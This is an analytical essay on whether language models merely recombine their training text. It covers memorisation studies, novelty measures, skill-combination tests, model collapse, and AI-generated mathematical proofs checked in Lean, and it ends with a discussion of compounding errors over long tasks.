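Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits, and it predicted them accurately. They then adapted it to the related task of predicting the force on a planet, which a model that had learned Newton's law should pick up from a few examples. The model failed to do so, and the formula that best described its answers was not Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb that worked for its original task.

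In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their own model ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise during training to make it more robust. It predicted well but still did not represent the force precisely. When it could use 100 earlier positions, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

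Newton's law needs only two positions. For a short time step Δt, it gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² × GM × r(t) / |r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. When Liu and colleagues restricted the transformer to the last two positions, probes recovered the force almost exactly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fit rose from about 0.9 to 0.999, while the fit for the ellipse fell from 0.998 to about 0.9.

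The same design can therefore learn either account, and both are models of the world, since planets do move in ellipses. This counts against the view of Chomsky and his co-authors that machine learning could not get beyond description and prediction. It also weakens Sutskever's argument that better prediction requires better understanding, because training for accuracy alone would have favoured the model that did not learn the force. That model, which used 100 positions, made the more accurate long-range predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise than a force estimated from two.

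## Whether models recombine what they have read

A stochastic parrot, as defined in 2021, stitches together "sequences of linguistic forms it has observed" in its training data. Whether language models do this depends on how long a sequence has to be. Nearly every sentence anyone writes fits the description if a single word counts as a sequence. If a sequence has to be a sentence or a paragraph, researchers can test the description by searching the training text, and it may turn out to be false.

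The answer also depends on how close a match has to be. Suppose the training text contains "The kettle is hot, so do not touch it." A model that writes the same sentence has copied it verbatim. "The pan is hot, so do not touch it" is a near copy. "Keep your hands off the kettle until it cools" puts familiar content in new words. "A kettle wrapped in a sleeping bag will still be warm at dawn" is new content, whether or not it is true, if no training text makes the same point in other words. Verbatim copying is easy to search for, but nobody can search for every possible wording of an idea.

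### Counting new word sequences

The usual measure of novelty is the share of n-word sequences in a model's output that are absent from its training text:

novelty(n) = new n-word sequences in the output ÷ all n-word sequences in the output

A model trained on just two sentences, "the kettle is on the stove" and "the cat is on the mat", could write "the cat is on the stove".

| n | Sequences in the output | New sequences | Novelty |
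|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

This is literally stitching, because every four-word piece of the sentence has appeared before, but the sentence as a whole and its claim about the cat are new.

People reuse short sequences too, so the figures mean little without a comparison to human writing. In 2021, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used a set of analyses called RAVEN to compare human text with text from GPT-2 and three other models. The models' text was much less novel than human text in short-range structure, such as which words depend on each other grammatically, but as novel or more so in larger structures, such as the overall form of a sentence. Even so, GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Its new text was usually grammatical but fairly often had problems of meaning, such as contradicting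 itself.

In 2024 William Merrill and colleagues found a different pattern in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Pythia's text was less novel than human text for sequences longer than four tokens, and more novel for shorter ones. Larger models and less random sampling lowered novelty. The comparison with people therefore depends on the model and the settings, but both studies found copied and new sequences.

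*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that takes seconds to compare a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data and highlight long or unusual matches. In a story in the style of Tolkien, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct answer to a competition problem, it found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. Anyone who solves that problem might write the same line, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

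Exact matching also misses near copies, so a high novelty score is weak evidence of new content. If someone copies a page but replaces every tenth word with a new one, every ten-word sequence on the page counts as novel. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

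### Books stored inside models

A model can reproduce long passages only if its parameters have stored them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply, a passage reaches this threshold only if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. As a check, they also tested books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations came anywhere near the threshold.

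Memorisation varied greatly between books and models. The table shows the share of each of two novels that lay within passages a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the Harry Potter book, but only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that both novels came from. The most heavily memorised books were often popular ones, which websites also quote at length.

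Cooper and colleagues then gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the book's first line. Their program searched for the most probable continuation and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. It produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The procedure involved no random draws, so the copying was not stochastic.

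For most of the 200 books, the models reproduced very little. But tests with short prompts understate how much the models had stored. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Researchers have also obtained memorised training text from commercial models.

A rough calculation shows why a model cannot store everything this way. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or 45 terabytes at three bytes each. The model is therefore about 0.3% of the size of its training text, which is smaller than ordinary compression could make that text.

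These results partly support Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry image, since hardly any of the wording of most books survives. But a few famous books survive almost word for word, whereas Chiang wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence "won't find it" (quoted in the kottke.org post *Ted Chiang*).

### Combining skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argued that large models do more than repeat or reword their training text. They argued that these models combine skills, such as recognising irony or working out what a pronoun refers to, in ways the training text never did. They assume that each piece of text requires a few such skills, chosen at random.

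Their argument starts from a scaling law for a model's average prediction penalty, L:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms are avoidable error, and increasing both N and D tenfold roughly halves them.

Arora and Goyal use a well-known example to connect avoidable error to comprehension: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence is certain it was the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.7, all of it avoidable. If failures to understand cause most of the avoidable error, a model that halves this error must understand more.

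They then prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Under their assumptions, a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, handles pairs of skills about as well as the smaller model handled single ones. Another tenfold increase in both extends this to four skills at a time. The training text cannot contain every set of four drawn from thousands of skills, so the model must be able to use combinations it has never seen.

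This would answer Marcus's objection that scaling laws measure prediction and not comprehension, but only by assuming that comprehension errors shrink at the same rate as avoidable error. The detective novel shows how that assumption could fail, because a model can greatly lower its average penalty without ever solving the murder. The theory therefore needed an experimental test.

Yu, Kaur, Arora, Goyal and colleagues (2023) designed *Skill-Mix*, a test of whether models can combine skills. They listed 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and gardening. For each question, a program picks some skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills.

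One question asked for a passage about duelling that used four skills. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" (a metaphor) and says victory is as certain as an object falling to the ground (everyday physics). The duellist claims to be nimble because most renowned duellists are (a statistical syllogism), and says that only uneven ground could cause a defeat (self-serving bias). The passage was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its answer.

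GPT-4 earned full marks on 36% of the combinations of five skills. This fell to 24% when answers lost points for naming the skills they were meant to show, and to 12% when the researchers also left out the 17 most common skills. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 4% on the easiest version and zero on the other two.

### How many combinations were really new

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills out of 100, which is too few to show that most of these combinations never occurred in the training text. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences, more than 600 for every combination. Pairing each set of skills with 100 different topics raises the number of combinations to only about 7.5 billion.

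The inference depends on how rare the skills and topics are. After removing the common skills, Yu and colleagues estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a particular set of five skills and a particular topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

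So at most about 7% of the combinations occur anywhere in the collection, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had occurred, the other five percentage points, or about two-fifths of its successes, must have been on new combinations. The argument is much stronger with six skills, because at most 0.1% of the combinations would have occurred and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

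Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. Several skills on the list are forms of argument, which may well appear together in debates and textbooks. If five skills occurred together on a topic twice as often as estimated, or if GPT-4's secret training data were twice the size of RedPajama, the limit would rise to 14% and the guarantee for five skills would disappear. For the six-skill guarantee to disappear, the rate of co-occurrence or the size of the training data would have to be about 80 times the figure used.

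The scores are also somewhat generous. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and only the best of three attempts counted. The researchers checked samples of the grading by hand, and in a small trial, human graders differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. But if strict graders had rejected half of the successful answers, the five-skill result would no longer show anything new, though the six-skill result would still hold.

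In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, Hinton said the work convincingly showed that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot. Arora was more careful, and said it was evidence of originality, not accuracy. A duellist's boast, for example, can be original without being true. New mathematical proofs are stronger evidence of new content, because others can check whether they are correct.

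Bender declined to comment to Quanta, citing a lack of time, but has since replied to this kind of objection that "stochastic" always meant remixing, not copying. This fits the 2021 definition. Yu and colleagues had tested a different definition, under which a parrot uses only combinations of skills and topics it has already seen. But if any new arrangement of familiar pieces counts as remixing, no new text could show that a model is not a stochastic parrot. The disagreement is then about whether the remixing happens "without any reference to meaning", which novelty scores cannot settle.

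### Chiang's prediction about training text

In February 2023 Chiang predicted that OpenAI would have made "every effort" to keep text written by ChatGPT or any other language model out of GPT-4's training data. He reasoned that repeatedly saving a compressed image makes it blurrier, and that training on a model's text should degrade the next model in the same way. He also proposed judging a model's quality by whether a company is willing to train a new model on its output.

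GPT-4 came out the next month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), most of the text for the model's initial training dated from before September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release. That text could have contained almost no ChatGPT output, whether or not OpenAI tried to exclude it, so Chiang's prediction went largely untested for the initial training. The prediction was wrong about post-training, where OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to make GPT-4 fabricate less, and used copies of GPT-4 to judge whether answers followed OpenAI's rules.

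His reasoning about repeated copying has better support. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. Perplexity (e raised to the average penalty, so lower is better) rose from about 20 to 28, equivalent to a rise in the average penalty from 3.0 to 3.3. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

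Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, and a model writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it from them.

However, the damage was minor when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on this "model collapse" and found eight definitions. Many of the best-known results assume that developers throw away all earlier data at each step, which they do not do in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare material a real danger.

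Developers have since deliberately included model-written text in initial training. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned partly from textbook-style material written by other models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to compare mixtures of model-written and ordinary text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web pages reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same penalty on human-written text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web pages alone. Training only on reworded pages brought no such gain, and training only on model-written textbooks gave clearly worse results.

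The photocopy comparison fits the textbooks better than the reworded web pages. A model that writes a textbook chapter from an outline has to supply most of the content from memory, while a model that rewords a web page can work from the original and make it clearer without losing much. Some model-written text now passes Chiang's test, since companies consider it good enough to train on, though Kang and colleagues' results suggest using it to supplement human writing rather than replace it.

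## Arithmetic and mathematics

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains one of the few predictions in this debate specific enough to check against later models, about an addition problem taught in the first year of school. Six years later, language models were resolving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

### Three plus five

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue the text five times. Four of the continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text, because the task requires interpreting words in a world outside language, in this case arithmetic.

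The test was weaker than it looks. Most of the continuations read like fragments of stories, one of them about characters named Elsa, Anna and Olaf. Characters in stories sometimes get sums wrong, so a model continuing a story may write a wrong sum too. Five continuations are also a very small sample. If GPT-2 had given "eight" a probability of 0.3, more than any other answer, there would have been a 17% chance that none of the five contained it.

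OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 provided a better test in May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented theirs. GPT-3 was a base model, so it counted as a pure language model. After seeing a few worked examples, it added two-digit numbers almost without error. It was less accurate with three digits and got most four- and five-digit sums wrong. Bender and Koller could still say that GPT-3 did not know what eight is, but their prediction that such a model would fail at the task was already false when their paper appeared.

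### Long sums

In 2023, Chiang took GPT-3's failures on long sums as a sign that it had never learned the rule for addition, because anyone who has learned to carry the one can add numbers of any length. GPT-3 might have picked up short sums from examples, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, compared with 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

Chiang was probably right that GPT-3 had no general rule for addition, because its accuracy fell far more steeply on longer numbers than occasional slips would explain. If a model adds each column correctly with probability p, it gets a whole n-digit sum right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is 98% for two digits and 95% for five. But memorised answers do not explain GPT-3's three-digit results either, because OpenAI searched the training data for those problems and found very few of them. GPT-3 had learned something between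 a general rule and a set of memorised answers.

Long sums are also harder for a model that writes the answer directly than for a child with a pencil. The model writes from left to right, so it has to resolve all the carries before it writes the first digit. For example, the sum of 49,999 and 50,000 is 99,999, but adding one more gives 100,000 and changes every digit. A child starts on the right and notes each carry, and a model that writes out its working can do the same.

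Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a related argument about multiplication in 2023. They found that accuracy dropped sharply as the numbers got longer, and concluded that transformers match pieces of calculation from their training data instead of learning the procedure. They also argued that small errors build up over many steps. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit products, so a model that gets each one right 99% of the time would get all 25 right only 78% of the time, not counting mistakes in adding them up.

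In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. They thought that making models larger would not be a practical way to solve such problems and that the field would need new methods. An OpenAI researcher, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in 2025, recalled that AI companies had still been testing models on grade-school problems in 2024. Their models had since done so well on MATH, and then on the harder AIME contest, that neither test was useful for comparing the best ones any more. This does not refute the forecast about larger models, because developers had also begun to reward models for correct answers and let them work for much longer before answering.

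### From contest problems to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students from more than 100 countries spend two days writing proofs for six problems. According to Scientific American, AI systems failed "spectacularly" at such problems until 2025. That July, models from OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal scores. The blog post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* notes that Google had given its model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints for the contest.

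Contest problems have known answers, and the first announcement about solving open problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found solutions that already existed. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it is retrieval, which the parrot description fits well.

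In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on ten research problems that specialists had already solved. After hearing from experts, the company judged in *First Proof submissions* that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. On May 20 it announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the conjecture both simple to explain and mathematically deep. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to the news site The Decoder. By August, mathematicians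 had already built on it, OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a map defined by polynomials stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

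OpenAI's September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow obeying these equations can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down. OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to translate it for the proof checker Lean.

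Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had by then spent almost a year on related problems, with much help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. So the agents produced the proof, but people had already given good reason to think the problem was within reach.

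On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much computing as about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so fewer than one in ten led to a release. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one, which also invalidated a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

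### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and the hypothesis limits how irregularly they can be spread. A week before Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, forecasters had expected one around 2035, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

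Alpöge guided Claude to the proof over months, not with a single prompt, and by his own account it far outpaced him near the end. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy said of him, in a remark that Marcus quotes, "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The result was about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no written version because those he had ran to more than 250,000 pages.

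Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists regard as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. For a table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, a fairly small circuit of additions and multiplications can still calculate the determinant, but by the new theorem, circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size is slightly stronger than OpenAI's, according to the figures in computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

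On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The website GeekRadar reported that the main result has been checked in Lean.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a person or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Even three plus five has a proof. Lean builds numbers by counting up from zero and defines addition one unit at a time, so the checker can work out that

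3 + 5 = (3 + 4) + 1 = ((3 + 3) + 1) + 1 = … = 8

Checking like this changes the effect of the accumulating errors that Dziri and colleagues described. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without a checker, it would write the whole proof correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, it needs only about 10,010 steps in all. The checker tests only whether a step is valid, so the model or a person still has to choose valid steps that lead towards the goal.

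Lean code can compile without being a proof, because Lean has a placeholder for assuming a result without proving it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for using this placeholder. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The table gives the answers for the Riemann hypothesis, taken from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

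| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched. |
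| Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. |

### Search plus checking

Blind guessing cannot find long proofs, even if a program throws away the wrong guesses. A proof with 50 steps and only ten plausible choices at each would have 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. A sceptic who says that the model only makes guesses for a program to check must still explain what steers the search towards the few sequences that succeed.

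The order of events also counts against this view, since OpenAI says the agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before the Lean translation began. Only 162 of the 722 October manuscripts came with a Lean check, and the Jacobian counterexample hardly needed one. A person guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but little of the work on results that came from a single prompt.

The successes do not show what a pure language model could do, because these systems also learned from rewards and many of them used tools. The successes also do not settle whether a model understands its proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that definition, 17 million lines that nobody has understood are not a proof. But this is a claim about what the code does for people, and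 Claude may or may not understand an argument that no person has yet followed.

The results do count against the parrot paper's claim that the reader supplies the coherence of a model's text. No reader had understood Alpöge's proof when it passed its checks, so its coherence cannot have come from one. Bender and colleagues could answer that Lean handles only form, because it applies rules to symbols, and that people supply the meaning when they read the theorem at the end. But then manipulating form can achieve much more in mathematics than Bender and Koller thought when they said that three plus five was beyond a language model.

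On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He added a note that the title was ironic after many people on social media scolded him for using a demeaning term.

### Proofs that nobody has read

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and using it. Proofs now take almost no effort to produce, but human attention is as scarce as ever, and DeMillo and Lipton object to a company deciding for mathematicians how to use theirs.

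Some critics doubt that a formal statement always captures the intended problem. Under Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to define exactly which solids the formula covers. A model could make a similar mistake when it translates a problem into Lean, and then correctly prove the wrong statement.

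The Navier–Stokes result shows that this worry is reasonable. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, it seems to qualify for the prize only through a disputed loophole in the rules. Torres reports that three mathematicians have also shown that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check is no evidence that the written argument is right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids both problems, because the formal statement was in Mathlib beforehand and there is no written version that could differ from the code. As of mid-November, though, nobody had asked Buzzard's questions about many of the October results.

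DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. In the summer of 2026, people used AI to find faults in Lean, and its official checker accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. At least one independent checker also missed the error. The Riemann verification used several more checkers, two of which had correctness proofs, and ran them on an exported file that could not execute hidden code. The proofs about the checkers still assume set theory and ordinary computers, but mathematicians who referee a paper by hand also rely on set theory, and they make more mistakes than a computer does.

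The remaining objection would apply even to a perfect checker. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof is useful because people take its ideas and apply them elsewhere, so a manuscript that teaches graduate students nothing has a utility of "effectively zero". Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, had taken a different view in October in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026). He values understanding above solving open problems, but thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains nothing. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, and would not consider the work finished until he understood why the answer was true.

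Testing whether a number is prime is one example. Alpöge's code proves a generalised form of the hypothesis. Mathematicians have long known that if this form holds, an odd number n is prime whenever it passes a certain quick test with every base up to 2(ln n)², which is fewer than a million bases for a number of 300 digits. That result no longer depends on an unproved assumption, although nobody has fully understood the proof. The practical gain is small, because there were already other ways to prove that a number is prime, but the proof removes the same condition from every theorem that assumed the hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians do not go around removing such conditions and that the conditional theorems were valid anyway. They were, but nobody could be sure that their conclusions were true.

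Readability is still a serious problem. One October manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found it so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, according to texts her husband published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. She also called its central construction "completely new" and bizarre, unlike the tools specialists had been using. This is some evidence that the model did more than reassemble known arguments, although she had only just begun to read the manuscript.

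Models can also help with the reading. Moshkovitz used Astra, an OpenAI model, to collect claims scattered across the manuscript into a clear statement. When the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, readers using various models reported problems within about eight hours. By November 25 there was also a 76,000-line version of Alpöge's proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed with computer checks. It is still far too long to read easily. But in picturing an archive that stays unread, DeMillo and Lipton assume that nobody revises a proof after its first version.

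Hugo Duminil-Copin, a mathematician in Geneva, grants that the best models are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks. In *Care for a little more AI?* (Duminil-Copin, 2026), he describes his years of failed attempts to prove θ(p_c) = 0, the best-known conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random networks. Through those attempts he met his main co-author and came up with dozens of ideas that later solved other problems. He expects AI to prove the conjecture before people do, and fears that mathematicians will miss what they would have found while working on it.

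## Coding and long tasks

When a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker catches each mistake before later steps can build on it. Most long tasks have no such checker. LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models will fail at them because they write one token at a time, and each token adds another chance of error.

### A small chance of error at every step

Demin, in *Objective-Driven AI*, wrote down the formula from a talk LeCun gave that year. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the probability that all n steps are right is

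P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Even a low error rate ruins a long enough task:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, but not that it could remove the problem. In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded on a slide that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". "Auto-regressive" means that a model predicts each token from the ones before it. He showed the same conclusion at New York University in September 2025, according to the news site PPC Land.

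Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct but it is an open question whether real systems meet its assumptions. The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, that a mistake at one step does not change the risk at the next, and that the model can never correct a mistake. As Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might instead pull a model's text back towards the truth.

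The assumption that a model cannot correct its mistakes matters most. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but finds and fixes 99% of those mistakes. Only 0.01% of steps then contain a lasting error, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one rises from 0.004% to about 90%. A coding agent can find and fix mistakes by running its program and reading the error message. A model without tools cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last line was wrong and work it out again.

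Some tokens are also riskier than others. Many only complete a word or a stock phrase, and often several choices would work equally well. If only 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could make it wrong, each with a probability of 1%, the answer is right about 90% of the time. Developers have also found that models solve more problems when they write out long reasoning first, whereas the formula implies that every extra token lowers the chance of success.

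### Testing long execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep following instructions when they are given all the knowledge and the plan they need. They gave each model a list of words with assigned numbers, then told it at every turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. Small models that were almost perfect on a single turn soon lost track of the total, while larger models stayed accurate for much longer.

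Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to vary the share that were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong, even though it had all the information it needed. Errors were therefore not independent, and the formula overestimated these models' accuracy. Making the models larger did not remove the effect.

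Letting a model reason before each answer removed most of it. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single answer, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. Sinha and colleagues use much the same algebra as LeCun to reach a more hopeful conclusion. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693. Two models that score almost the same on a test of single steps can therefore differ tenfold in the length of the tasks they can handle.

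Two months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, described a system that made more than a million moves without an error. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

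The system used a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call received the current position and a known strategy for the puzzle, but no record of earlier attempts that might contain errors. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose a single call is right 99.8% of the time and, as the worst case, all wrong answers agree with each other. The chance that the wrong answer wins the vote is

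(0.002 / 0.998)³ ≈ 0.000000008

or about 0.8% over the whole puzzle. Without voting, the same model would make about 2,100 mistakes.

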